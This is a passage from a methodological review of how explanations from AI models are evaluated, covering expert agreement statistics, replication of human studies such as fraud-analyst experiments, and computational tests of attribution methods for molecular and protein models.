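Some studies report the reliability of a single rater, while others report the reliability of the whole panel's average rating. Readers who miss the distinction can mistake a panel of experts who often disagree for one that nearly always agrees.

The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two. Suppose a single chemist's ratings of explanations have a reliability of 0.3, and a laboratory wants its panel's average to exceed 0.8. For nine and ten chemists, the formula gives

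$$\rho_9 = \frac{9 \times 0.3}{1 + 8 \times 0.3} = \frac{2.7}{3.4} \approx 0.79 \qquad \rho_{10} = \frac{10 \times 0.3}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} = \frac{3.0}{3.7} \approx 0.81$$

so the laboratory needs ten. It could then report a reliability of 0.81, which most readers would call good, even though any two of its chemists agree no better than before. When the single-rater figure is zero or below, as with Yao and colleagues' two experts, a larger panel of similar raters won't help.

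*Comparative Performance of AI Models and Clinicians in Evidence-Based Cardiovascular Disease Management* reports agreement both for a single expert and for the average of six, who rated answers about heart disease in people with HIV. For accuracy, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.755 for one expert and 0.949 for the average of six, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Experts agreed less on readability, with ICCs of 0.681 and 0.927, but averaging narrowed the gap between the two criteria from 0.074 to 0.022.

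#### An ICC of 0.945 and a kappa of 0.22

The gap can be much wider with a large panel. In Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, 31 clinicians checked AI summaries of 30 hospital discharge letters. For each summary, they answered 61 yes-or-no questions about layout, such as whether a section was present, and 33 about whether the content was correct. The ICC over all the questions was 0.945, but Fleiss' kappa for the content questions was 0.22.

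The figures differ partly because they cover different questions. Layout was easier to agree on, but the ICC for the content questions alone was still 0.908.

Deschepper and colleagues attribute the discrepancy largely to lopsided answers, since clinicians answered yes to 88% of the layout questions and 78% of the content questions. Lopsided answers do lower kappa. They should lower a single-rater ICC by about as much, though, because the two statistics nearly coincide for yes-or-no answers. Averaging explains the figures better. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards turns the reliability of an average of 31 raters into the reliability of one:

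$$\rho = \frac{\rho_{31}}{31 - 30\rho_{31}} = \frac{0.908}{31 - 30 \times 0.908} \approx 0.24$$

Fleiss' kappa for whether the content was correct, regardless of error type, was also 0.24. For all the questions together, the formula reduces the ICC of 0.945 to 0.36, which equals the median kappa between pairs of clinicians. The published figures are therefore consistent if the ICCs describe the average of the whole panel. A second panel of 31 similar clinicians would produce very similar averages, but one clinician's answer to a content question only weakly predicts a colleague's.

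The clinicians also gave each summary an overall score from 1 to 4. The ICC for these scores was 0.776, which on the same assumption comes to 0.10 for one clinician. One model wrote all 30 summaries from one prompt, so they may have been similar in quality, which would lower the ICC. Even so, a hospital that asked one doctor to give each summary an overall score would learn very little about which summaries were better.

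#### When a larger panel seems to agree more

The same effect can distort comparisons between panels. In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), eight experts judged procedures for making materials. The paper compares the full panel with the three experts from the organisation whose members were most confident, using the ICC for each panel's average. The table adds the reliability of a single expert, calculated with the formula.

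| Criterion | Average of eight | One of the eight | Average of three | One of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate materials | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Appropriate equipment | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Complete procedure | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Feasible procedure | −0.58 | −0.05 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

The larger panel's higher figure for materials (0.80 against 0.61) comes entirely from averaging more people, because a single expert is equally reliable in both panels. The paper, however, takes it as a sign of better consensus. The feasibility figure also shrinks, from −0.58 to −0.05, when calculated for a single expert, which indicates no agreement rather than active opposition.

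The contrast on feasibility remains after the correction. The three confident experts agreed moderately about which procedures would work, while the full panel did not agree at all. The three experts' confidence may reflect real knowledge. But they also came from one organisation, where people probably share equipment, habits and knowledge of what has failed. A procedure may be feasible in their laboratory but not in another, in which case both the agreement inside the group and the disagreement outside it would be correct.

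### Criteria that change with the use

Experts may also disagree because they have different purposes in mind. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 specialists in explainable AI how important 12 criteria were for six uses of an explanation. They asked 32 online workers with investing experience the same questions about five of those uses.

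For auditing a model, faithfulness scored clearly higher than the other criteria, averaging 4.66 out of 5 across both groups. For getting a first idea of what a system can do, ease of understanding tied with two other criteria for the highest score, and some respondents said they would give up a little faithfulness to get explanations that were easier to understand. For learning about the subject itself, stability had the highest average.

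The specialists and the online workers differed on some criteria. For decision support, the specialists ranked answering follow-up questions first, while the workers ranked it seventh. The workers cared more than the specialists about explanations tailored to their own needs, rating this 3.88 overall against 3.14. Liao and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that people's opinions about what they need may not match what helps them.

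Learning about the subject is the use closest to biochemistry, and for that use the specialists ranked novelty and fit with the user's existing knowledge lowest. A study that asks chemists whether highlighted atoms match their intuition measures something close to that fit. However, the survey's scenarios were about investment, loans, hiring, diagnosis and criminal justice, and a research chemist might well rank novelty higher.

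Raters who agree on every fact can still disagree about which explanation is better if they need it for different purposes. Suppose two chemists both give explanation A a 5 for faithfulness and a 2 for ease of understanding, and explanation B a 3 for faithfulness and a 5 for ease of understanding. One is auditing the model and puts 80% of the weight on faithfulness, so she prefers A. The other is new to the project and puts 80% on ease of understanding, so he prefers B.

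| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist auditing the model | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Chemist new to the project | 2.6 | 4.6 |

If the researchers collected only an overall score, two experts would seem to contradict each other. Collecting a separate score for each criterion and stating a purpose would remove the contradiction.

### What tight rubrics achieve

Experts can agree closely when researchers define the task narrowly. *Evaluating a Guideline-Integrated Clinical Interaction Framework Vs a Standard Large Language Model Interaction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of prompting a language model for dietary advice to people with recurrent kidney stones. Three reviewers scored the advice without knowing which method had produced it. They had a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5 and, for each of the 30 cases, a reference answer agreed by two senior specialists.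 The intraclass correlations (ICCs) were between 0.96 and 0.99 for the average of the three reviewers, equivalent to about 0.89 or more for a single reviewer. Kappa for whether the advice was safe was 0.94.

Two features of the design made it easier for the experts to agree. In the main experiment, the methods differed widely, with one scoring a median of 5 on every criterion and the other between 3 and 3.67. The experts could also base much of their judgement on a comparison with the model answers. Two other specialists might have written different model answers, though, and in a field with no settled guidelines, agreeing on a standard would be harder than scoring against one.

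In *From Intention to Implementation*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to assess 18 AI-written plans for a biomedical study. The experts marked each step of each plan as correct or not, and their agreement, measured with kappa, was 0.85. They also gave each plan one score for detail and one for structure. Their agreement on these scores, measured with Kendall's W, was 0.68 for detail and 0.61 for structure.

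These last figures can't be compared directly with 0.85, because W averages about 0.33 rather than 0 when three raters rank at random. W values of 0.68 and 0.61 correspond to average correlations of about 0.52 and 0.42 between pairs of experts. Breaking a judgement into small factual questions therefore seems to have increased agreement considerably, although correctness may simply be easier to agree on than detail or structure.

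Luo and colleagues sensibly left completeness and logical order out of the experts' task, because researchers can design different but equally valid experiments. The experts' high agreement therefore applies only to questions that Luo and colleagues expected them to be able to settle.

Instructions don't guarantee agreement. Deschepper and colleagues gave their clinicians a manual, a live demonstration and a question session, though much of this covered how to use the software, and the kappa for content was still 0.22. Yao and colleagues recommend that raters in future studies first score practice examples and discuss where they differ. This would probably have helped with the discharge letters, where some clinicians disagreed about what an instruction such as "show temporary medication" covered. In one letter, vitamin D was on the admission list but missing from the discharge list, and the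 model labelled it "unchanged". Only some clinicians counted this as a hallucination.

### Error or legitimate difference

When kappa is low, researchers can often find out whether some experts are wrong, the experts understood the question differently, or more than one answer is defensible.

Experts' wrong answers can help show whether they disagree because a question has more than one valid answer or because individuals lack some knowledge. *ChemExplain* (2026) had eight chemists answer 600 multiple-choice questions about explanations in chemistry without seeing the papers the questions came from. At least five of the eight chose the intended answer on 94% of the questions, but two or three chemists got it wrong on 414 of them. If another option had been equally valid, those chemists should have agreed on it. On 321 of the 414 they chose different wrong options, which suggests gaps in individual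 knowledge. One chemist's score of 94.1% on questions from their own field also fits this explanation. The other 93 questions are worth rechecking, because a shared wrong answer could be a common misconception or a reasonable alternative that the question's author missed.

Multiple-choice questions with one intended answer leave little room for legitimate difference, so this result is better evidence of chemists' knowledge than of their judgement of open-ended explanations. To study that judgement, researchers can show chemists some items twice, as Choung and colleagues did. If chemists contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is noise and averaging will reduce it. But averaging hides a real difference of opinion if chemists repeat their own answers and still disagree with each other. For example, half a panel might consistently rate an explanation 5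 because they have seen its proposed mechanism work, while the other half consistently rate it 1 because they have seen the mechanism fail. Averaging would then give a precise score of 3 that matches no panelist's opinion.

Kutchukian and colleagues argue that low consensus need not mean low expertise, for three reasons that apply to drug discovery. A problem may have several good solutions, since companies often develop different drugs for the same target. The basic science is still developing. The goals and the standards a drug has to meet also keep changing. Weather forecasters agree with one another more than stockbrokers do, but this may reflect the difficulty of what they predict more than their skill.

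These reasons apply to some judgments about explanations more than others. Which of two good explanations is more useful can depend on the chemist and the project, so disagreement within a panel is itself a finding. But whether an amide forms a hydrogen bond in a particular active site has one answer, and if chemists disagree about it, some of them are mistaken. Their disagreement still shows that the field's knowledge does not settle the question and that an experiment would be more informative than another opinion.

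Experimental measurements are noisy too. *DISSOLVR* cites estimates that measurements of a compound's solubility from different laboratories vary by 0.6 to 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of four to six. Chemists respond by repeating the measurement, looking for differences in method and reporting the uncertainty. Researchers can treat expert ratings the same way.

Researchers should avoid raising agreement by narrowing the panel. Three chemists from one laboratory may produce a higher kappa than eight from different ones, as happened with feasibility in the materials study, but the kappa doesn't show which assumptions the three share, and nobody on the panel is likely to object if those assumptions are wrong.

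## Whether results hold when a study is repeated or redesigned

Suppose a study finds that medicinal chemists pick better enzyme inhibitors when they see highlighted atoms. Another laboratory could check the finding in three ways:

- Repeat the study exactly, with the same molecules, instructions and analysis. People remember their earlier answers, so the closest researchers usually get is to recalculate the results from the original data. If the numbers differ, somebody made an error or left a step out of the paper.
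- Run the same study with new chemists. If the benefit disappears, it may have been chance, or it may have depended on who took part.
- Change the design, for example by showing a more realistic share of inactive molecules. If the benefit disappears now, the original result may still be right for the original task, but the laboratory can't rely on it for the new one.

One failed repeat does not refute a study. Suppose the original study's estimated benefit was 1.96 standard errors above zero, just enough to count as statistically significant. Even if that estimate was exactly right, an identical study with new chemists would have a 50% chance of reaching significance, because half of repeats would produce a lower estimate. For an 80% chance, the original estimate would have to be about 2.8 standard errors above zero.

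Results from small studies are less likely to hold when the study is repeated. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers about evaluation in language research, notes that small samples exaggerate the effects they detect. A small study reaches significance only when its estimate is large, and the estimate is often large by luck. A repeat then has to detect an effect smaller than the published one.

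### What researchers leave out

Nobody can repeat a study without knowing what the researchers did. In 2025, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, reviewed 42 studies in which medical practitioners evaluated explanations. Most had no more than ten participants. Many also lacked basic details or safeguards:

| Detail or safeguard | Studies without it, out of 42 |
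|---|---|
| Preregistration (a public plan made before the study) | 42 |
| Any mention of pay or other reward | 38 |
| A clear statement of where the study took place | 29 |
| A statistical test of the results | 29 |
| A real decision about a patient's case | 24 |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. Another team could probably repeat a study without knowing whether the doctors took part at home or in a hospital, but it would have more trouble with the 21 studies that described the participants' screens and questions only in words. Missing information about rewards can also matter, because a reward can give participants a stake in the result. This happened in one of the few studies that mentioned a reward, which gave participants co-authorship of the paper.

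The choice of comparison is a bigger weakness. Sixteen studies evaluated an explanation method without comparing it with anything. In a breakdown of 41 of the studies, only two compared an AI that gave explanations with the same AI without them, the comparison that isolates what the explanations add.

Half of the 42 studies reported a positive effect, and 15 of those 21 did not test it statistically. Babakov and colleagues suggest that skipping statistical tests leads to overly optimistic conclusions. Their figures are weak evidence for this, since 54% of the untested studies and 46% of the tested ones were positive, and chance could easily produce that gap among so few papers. The safer conclusion is that nobody knows how many of the 15 untested positive results were due to chance.

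*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) examined 220 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. In 194 of them, the researchers gave no reason for the number of participants. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

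Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the papers drew conclusions about users or people in general, such as "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations." One broad sentence was enough to put a paper in this group. The papers with broad claims were more likely to justify their sample sizes (23 of 150) than the more careful ones (3 of 70). Their samples were not significantly larger when all the quantitative papers were compared, but they were when Peters and Carman left out papers that had not been peer reviewed.

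Their audit covers few studies like those in biochemistry. Only 23 of the 220 studies were aimed at domain experts, and the audit excluded any study with five or fewer participants. That rule would exclude the studies in which two graduates judged REx's drug-repurposing paths and five chemists judged ether0's reasoning.

Pičulin and colleagues found similar faults in their much larger set of 607 papers. Most of the studies did not use a placebo, give enough information to repeat the work, compare the explanation with a baseline, or discuss their own limitations. Most also used participants and settings that were little like the real ones.

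### Two repeats that disagree

Language researchers have gone furthest in repeating human evaluations, through a project called ReproHum in which laboratories rerun one another's published experiments. Belz and colleagues described the obstacles in a 2023 paper, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*. Dhar and colleagues cite this work as evidence that poor documentation is a particular problem for human evaluations.

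One of the experiments that laboratories managed to repeat concerned explanations. In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues built models that explain why a news claim is true or false. Three of their colleagues ranked three explanations of each claim by coverage, meaning whether an explanation included all the important points. A person had written one explanation, and two models had produced the others. One model had learned to write explanations separately from judging claims, while the other had learned both tasks together.

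Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated the ranking for 40 claims with three doctoral students with fact-checking experience. They also recalculated the original results for those claims. A lower average rank is better.

| | Written by a person | Model trained separately | Model trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original results | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Original raters, same 40 claims | 1.47 | 1.88 | 1.69 |
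| New raters | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.83 |

The order was the same each time, and Loakman and Lin conclude that their results support the original findings. Individual rankings varied more. One student preferred the jointly trained model to the human writer. Another ranked the two models almost equally, with averages of 1.88 and 1.85, a difference of one place on one of the 40 claims.

The correlation between the two panels' average ranks for each explanation was 0.54. This sounds modest, but it is about as high as such raters could produce. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that resembles kappa, was about 0.27 in the original panel and 0.35 in the new one. If these values are roughly equivalent to the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.62 for averages of three. Even if both panels had been judging exactly the same quality, the expected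 correlation would be only

$$\sqrt{0.53 \times 0.62} \approx 0.57$$

Nothing in the repeat therefore suggests that the new raters were judging something different. But another repeat of the same experiment from the same year, *ReproHum #0087-01* (Gao, Ruan and Wan, 2024), found drastically different rankings, using almost the same set-up with some changes to the guidelines and the screen. It could not confirm one of the original paper's important conclusions. Its raters agreed with each other slightly more than the original raters had, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Based on the cases they examined, Gao and colleagues suggest that their raters may have understood coverage differently.

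In biochemistry, two panels could each be consistent and still rank the same explanations differently. When asked whether an explanation of an enzyme inhibitor covers the important points, one panel might look only for contacts between the molecule and the enzyme, while another might also expect a reason why the molecule spares related enzymes.

Even recalculations of the original agreement differed. Loakman and Lin got 0.27, close to the published 0.26. Gao and colleagues got 0.12 and reported that the published figure did not match the raw data. The teams may have used different versions of the statistic, since one version treats ranks as ordered and another treats them as unrelated categories.

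Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this kind with chemists or biologists judging explanations in their own science. The best evidence on professionals comes from a different field and concerns a change of design.

### The same fraud analysts under a different design

Jesus and colleagues (2021) worked with a large online shop whose AI model scores each order for fraud risk. The shop automatically approves low-risk orders and declines high-risk ones, and human analysts review most of those in between. Three professional analysts judged past orders with the order data alone, with the AI's score added, and with both the score and an explanation. The explanations came from three feature-attribution methods (LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter). Jesus and colleagues reported a statistically significant rise in accuracy, which they attributed to the explanations.

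In 2024, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, published a redesigned version, with Jesus as one of the team. They kept the shop, the three explanation methods and the three analysts, used orders the analysts had not seen, and changed the following:

| | 2021 study | 2024 study | How the change could matter |
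|---|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate | Changes how much missed frauds count in accuracy, and perhaps how suspicious analysts are |
| Main measure | Accuracy and related scores | Money lost through wrong decisions | A few expensive mistakes can outweigh many cheap ones |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst | Analysts no longer have to guess when unsure |
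| Placebo explanations | None | Random and irrelevant features | Shows whether the content of an explanation matters |
| Orders per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 | Makes most estimates more precise |
| Questions after each decision | About the explanations only | The same in every condition | Allows a comparison of confidence with and without explanations |
| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts | Can reveal why an explanation failed to help |

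The new measure, percent dollar regret, gives different costs to different mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that blocking a legitimate order has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future business is worth three times the order. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the value of the order. They put the cost of approving a fraudulent order at three times its value. The measure is then

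$$\text{regret} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{legitimate orders blocked} + 3 \times \text{frauds approved}}{4 \times \text{all legitimate orders}}$$

with every quantity in dollars. The 4 in the denominator is the value of an order plus the customer's future business. Approving a $100 fraud therefore costs $300 and blocking a $100 legitimate order costs $80, although accuracy treats them as equal mistakes.

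The AI's score saved the analysts almost 30 seconds per order and raised their accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%. It hardly changed regret, because the analysts caught about the same share of frauds as before. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, regret or any other measure of the decisions. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14 seconds.

#### Which change made the difference

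Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that seemingly trivial design choices can lead to misleading conclusions about whether explanations help. The contrast supports this in general, but they changed too much at once to show which choice was responsible.

The new measure can't be the whole reason, since the explanations did not improve accuracy either. The share of frauds is a more interesting suspect. With only the AI's score, analysts caught 49.3% of frauds and blocked 12.0% of legitimate orders. With LIME they caught 38.7% and blocked 8.0%. At the real fraud rate, LIME came out slightly ahead on accuracy, at 83.2% against 82.2%. In a sample that was half fraudulent, accuracy would be the average of the share of frauds caught and the share of legitimate orders approved:

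$$\frac{49.3 + 88.0}{2} \approx 69\% \text{ with the score alone} \qquad \frac{38.7 + 92.0}{2} \approx 65\% \text{ with LIME}$$

The order reverses, even though the analysts' behaviour is the same in both calculations. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. A sample with more fraud makes LIME look worse, so the higher fraud rate does not explain the benefit that Jesus and colleagues found in the earlier study, unless it also changed how the analysts behaved.

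The 2021 result may also have been partly luck, since it too came from three people. The analysts had worked with these kinds of explanation before, and everyone saw the conditions in the same order, with the explanations last, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

The larger number of orders did not make every estimate more precise. At a fraud rate of 15%, 500 orders contain about 75 frauds, fewer than the 100 to 150 per condition in the earlier study. The 95% confidence interval for the drop from 49.3% to 38.7% of frauds caught runs roughly from a loss of 26 percentage points to a gain of 5. The study found no sign that explanations help, but a substantial harm or a small benefit in catching fraud remains possible.

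In drug discovery, if most of the molecules a laboratory considers are inactive, an experiment with equal numbers of active and inactive ones may rank explanation methods in the wrong order. Mistakes also differ in severity. Making a useless molecule wastes some weeks of work, but rejecting a good one could lose the project a drug.

#### A finding that survives changes of design

The analysts said they were sure of their decisions more often with explanations than with the score alone, by over 10 percentage points, but their decisions were no better. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a similar result from a very different task, a simplified version of matching scientific papers to suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, yet they made worse decisions than people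 without them.

Participants in Baer and colleagues' study, who predicted an AI's answers about line graphs, also overestimated how much they had understood. These experiments used different people, tasks and kinds of explanation, so people's tendency to overestimate how much explanations help them is less likely to be a result of any one study's design. This tendency is better established than any estimate of how much explanations improve decisions.

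### Placebos that experts can recognise

The real explanations in the fraud study listed the six features that most influenced the AI's score. Of the two placebos, one listed randomly chosen features and the other listed obviously irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in an order's timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address.

The analysts made about equally good decisions with the placebos and the real explanations, but they were less confident with the placebos. They also rated the available information as worse with the placebos than with no explanation, although the order data and AI score were the same. If a study had compared real and placebo explanations only on ratings, the real ones would have seemed successful.

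These low ratings also show a weakness in the placebos. A placebo pill works as a control because patients can't tell it from the drug, but the analysts evidently noticed that something was wrong. Chemists would probably be just as quick to notice a random scatter of highlighted atoms. A more demanding placebo would highlight a functional group that chemists expect to matter, chosen without using the model, so that it also looked plausible.

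Researchers also need to test how people perform with the AI's predictions alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists tried to predict low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with an AI that gave both predictions and explanations than with only their own knowledge. Since nobody saw the predictions without the explanations, the experiment could not show whether the explanations helped.

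### Preregistration, shared materials and templates

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, measures, sample size and rules for excluding data before they collect any. This makes it harder to try many comparisons and report only the successful ones. A study that compares four explanation methods with a control on five ratings makes 20 comparisons. If none of the methods had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be

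$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Preregistration takes little effort and requires no extra experts, so it is worthwhile for small studies. It does not correct an unrealistic task, though, and Jesus and colleagues could have preregistered their experiment in full and still used a sample that was half fraudulent.

Other people can find errors in a study more easily when its materials are shared. Both teams that repeated the fact-checking study could recalculate its results because they had the original ratings. However, a team that reuses materials may also reuse their faults. Dhar and colleagues cite a case in which software bugs persisted even though the results were reproducible. Drug companies may be unwilling to publish the molecules their chemists judged.

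Reporting templates deal with the omissions that Babakov and colleagues counted. Loakman and Lin, for example, completed a standard datasheet about their raters, instructions and procedure. Templates help only if they cover the right things, and Dhar and colleagues found that research institutions' checklists leave out many known problems.

A complete form would not have prevented raters from interpreting coverage in two ways. Researchers would do better to publish the kind of practice examples that Yao and colleagues recommend, with the reasons for each score. Peters and Carman sensibly suggest that authors report results in the past tense ("participants preferred" instead of "people prefer"), but this changes the claim without changing the evidence for it.

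### When three experts are all there are

Amarasinghe and colleagues used all three analysts available for the job. If the company only wants to know whether explanations help its own team, the results do not need to generalise to other people. But a developer who wants to sell the same explanations to other companies needs results that generalise, and three analysts are a small sample for that.

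A laboratory with three specialists in one kinase has the same problem. If there are no others to recruit, it can't repeat a study with new participants, and its own specialists may have learned from the first round. New molecules prevent them from reusing remembered answers, but not from applying what they learned. Each specialist has to work under every condition, so the laboratory should assign molecules to conditions at random, as the fraud study did with orders, and mix the conditions together so that the one with explanations doesn't always come last.

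Some remedies reduce the number of experts available for the main study. Babakov and colleagues recommend piloting a study on a small group and excluding those people from the main experiment, because they may have become biased in favour of the system. A team with 30 doctors can do this, but one with three specialists would have to run its pilot with less specialised chemists, who can find confusing instructions but may miss problems with the science. Full reporting can also conflict with privacy, since a colleague could probably identify a participant from a description of their speciality, employer and years of experience.

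The most promising solution is for several laboratories to run the same study and combine the results. Suppose differences between people, differences between items and leftover noise each have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Three experts who each rate the same 20 pairs of explanations would then estimate the average difference between two methods with a standard error of 0.51 points. If six laboratories each did this with their own experts and explanations, the standard error of the combined estimate would be 0.51 / √6, or about 0.21. Comparing the laboratories' results would also show whether the answer depends on local habits. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, recommend combining comparable studies in this way, but note that such reviews barely exist in language and machine-learning research.

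Researchers can also make better use of scarce experts by dropping weak explanation methods before the study begins. Chen and Talwalkar describe training a model on the information participants would see, including the explanation, and measuring how well it does the participants' task. An explanation that does not help the model may contain little that would help a person. On the fraud data, this check gave the same negative result as the human study. They recommend it only for choosing which methods to test on people, because the model does not imitate how people make decisions.

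## Tests that need no participants

Researchers can also test an explanation without asking anyone's opinion. They can compare it with a known answer, remove the parts of the input it highlights and rerun the model, look for a match in a database of established biology, or do an experiment on the molecule. The first three tests are computational. They spare researchers from having to find experts and reconcile their views, but each can mislead in a different way.

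### Comparing an explanation with a known answer

Researchers can create a known answer by planting a rule in the training labels, as McCloskey and colleagues did. For example, if the rule labels a molecule active when it contains an amide, researchers can check whether an explanation scores the amide's atoms above the others.

N-methylbutanamide is a small example. It has seven non-hydrogen atoms, and atoms 4, 5 and 6 form the amide. The table gives two possible explanations for a prediction that the molecule is active.

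| Atom | In the rule? | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Carbon at the end of the chain | No | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2. Carbon | No | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3. Carbon | No | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4. Carbon bonded to the oxygen | Yes | 0.12 | 0 |
| 5. Oxygen | Yes | 0.33 | 0 |
| 6. Nitrogen | Yes | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 7. Methyl carbon on the nitrogen | No | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen atom from the rule scores higher than a randomly chosen atom outside it, with ties counting as half. Three rule atoms and four others make 12 pairs. In explanation A, the rule atom scores higher in every pair except one, where atom 4 scores lower than atom 3. In explanation B, the rule atom scores higher in three pairs, ties in seven and scores lower in two.

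$$\text{AUROC}_A = \frac{11}{12} \approx 0.92 \qquad \text{AUROC}_B = \frac{3 + 7 \times 0.5}{12} \approx 0.54$$

Explanation B scores barely better than a random ranking. But suppose every amide in the training set had a methyl group on its nitrogen, and no other molecule had that arrangement. A model could then label every molecule correctly by detecting only a nitrogen with a methyl group, and explanation B would describe that model perfectly. This faithful explanation would get a low score because the model used a different cue that worked just as well.

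McCloskey and colleagues met this problem in most of the 16 rules they planted before their work on ADRB2. When a rule concerned a single chemical group, highlights from integrated gradients scored 0.97 or more. When a molecule had to contain a primary amine, an ether and a benzene ring, the highlights scored 0.70 for one type of network and 0.60 for another, although both networks classified new molecules almost perfectly. The researchers had balanced the data, with equal numbers of molecules for every combination of groups present and absent. For every rule with poor highlights, at least one edited molecule fooled the model. The models were therefore flawed, but inaccurate highlights could also have lowered the scores.

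Simpler rules give a model fewer chances to rely on a substitute cue. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* uses the B-XAIC benchmark, which requires models to detect features such as a phosphorus atom or an indole ring. A model could still infer the presence of phosphorus from the several oxygens usually attached to it in drug-like molecules.

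#### Networks built by hand

Researchers can remove the doubt about the model by building it themselves. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 neural networks without any training. Each detects a single motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. In networks of this type, bonded atoms exchange numerical messages. They set the networks' parameters so that a message passes only if both atoms and the bond between them are of the right kind. After several rounds, an atom is fully "switched on" only if the whole motif surrounds it, and a final step checks whether any atom in the molecule is fully switched on.

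The networks made no mistakes when each was run on more than five million molecules without its motif, including many near misses, and on molecules that contained it. So if an explanation of one of these networks highlights the wrong atoms, the explanation method is at fault.

Matuszek and colleagues then tested seven explanation methods. Two popular ones, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, did no better than chance on most motifs. Integrated gradients did best, but its success depended on the network's final step, which Matuszek and colleagues had written in two ways. Both versions gave the right answer every time. With one version, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 networks. With the other, which takes the maximum over all atoms, it did so for only one network. If a molecule contains the motif twice, taking the maximum may cause a method that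 follows gradients to mark only one copy as important.

The researchers knew every number in the networks, so they could also trace individual errors. In one molecule, integrated gradients ranked a ring carbon above a nitrogen that belonged to the motif, although the carbon had no effect on the prediction. The method moves from a blank input towards the real molecule. Along the way, the half-faded carbon briefly raised the network's internal values near the decision threshold, and the method counted this as influence, even though half-faded atoms do not occur in real molecules.

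These networks give the cleanest known answers for real molecules, but they cover a narrow range. None of the motifs contains a ring, because standard networks of this type can't reliably detect particular rings. This excludes much of what medicinal chemists work with. Trained networks also spread their calculations less neatly than hand-built ones, and nobody knows how often the same errors occur in them. Matuszek and colleagues advise against using the results to rank explanation methods.

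#### Measured sites in proteins

For proteins, laboratory experiments can provide a known answer. An epitope is the part of an allergen that the immune system recognises, and databases record which residues (amino acids in the protein chain) belong to known epitopes. In *Residue-Level Attributions in Protein Language Models Do Not Recover Allergen Epitopes*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three models that predict whether a protein is an allergen. The models classified proteins well, but on three scores, the residues their explanations highlighted matched the epitopes no better than chance.

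Yao, Song and colleagues found that the residues picked out by integrated gradients were still important to the model. They also substituted amino acids throughout the proteins, and the results suggested that the models respond to general chemical properties and overall composition. So the explanations apparently described the model correctly, even though they failed to explain allergy. Since the models apparently don't use epitopes, the benchmark measures scientific correctness rather than faithfulness, which is what they call it. The finding is still useful in practice, because a company that redesigned a food protein by altering the highlighted residues might lower the model's score without making the food safer.

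### Removing or keeping the highlighted part

A perturbation test needs no known answer. Let $f(G)$ be the model's output for a molecule $G$, and let $S$ be the part that the explanation highlights. Researchers can delete $S$ and see how far the output falls, or delete everything else and see how much of the output survives:

$$\text{necessity} = f(G) - f(G \setminus S) \qquad \text{loss of sufficiency} = f(G) - f(S)$$

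A good explanation has high necessity and a loss of sufficiency close to zero. Suppose the enzyme model gives a molecule a 0.95 probability of inhibition. If removing the amide lowers that probability to 0.30, the amide's necessity is 0.65. If the model still gives the amide alone a probability of 0.90, the loss of sufficiency is 0.05.

The two measures can disagree even when the explanation is correct. If the molecule has two amides and either is enough for the prediction, deleting one might lower the output only to 0.93. That amide's necessity would then be 0.02, even though the prediction depends on amides. Similarly, in *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (2026), removing the highlighted connections between residues barely changed the protein model's output because many other sets of connections supported the same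 prediction.

#### What deletion does to a molecule

The main objection is that a molecule with a piece missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing piece was unimportant. In practice, software usually sets the atoms' features to zero instead of deleting them, which leaves blank atoms still bonded to the rest of the molecule. No such substance exists, and the arrangement of the blank atoms can still affect the model's output.

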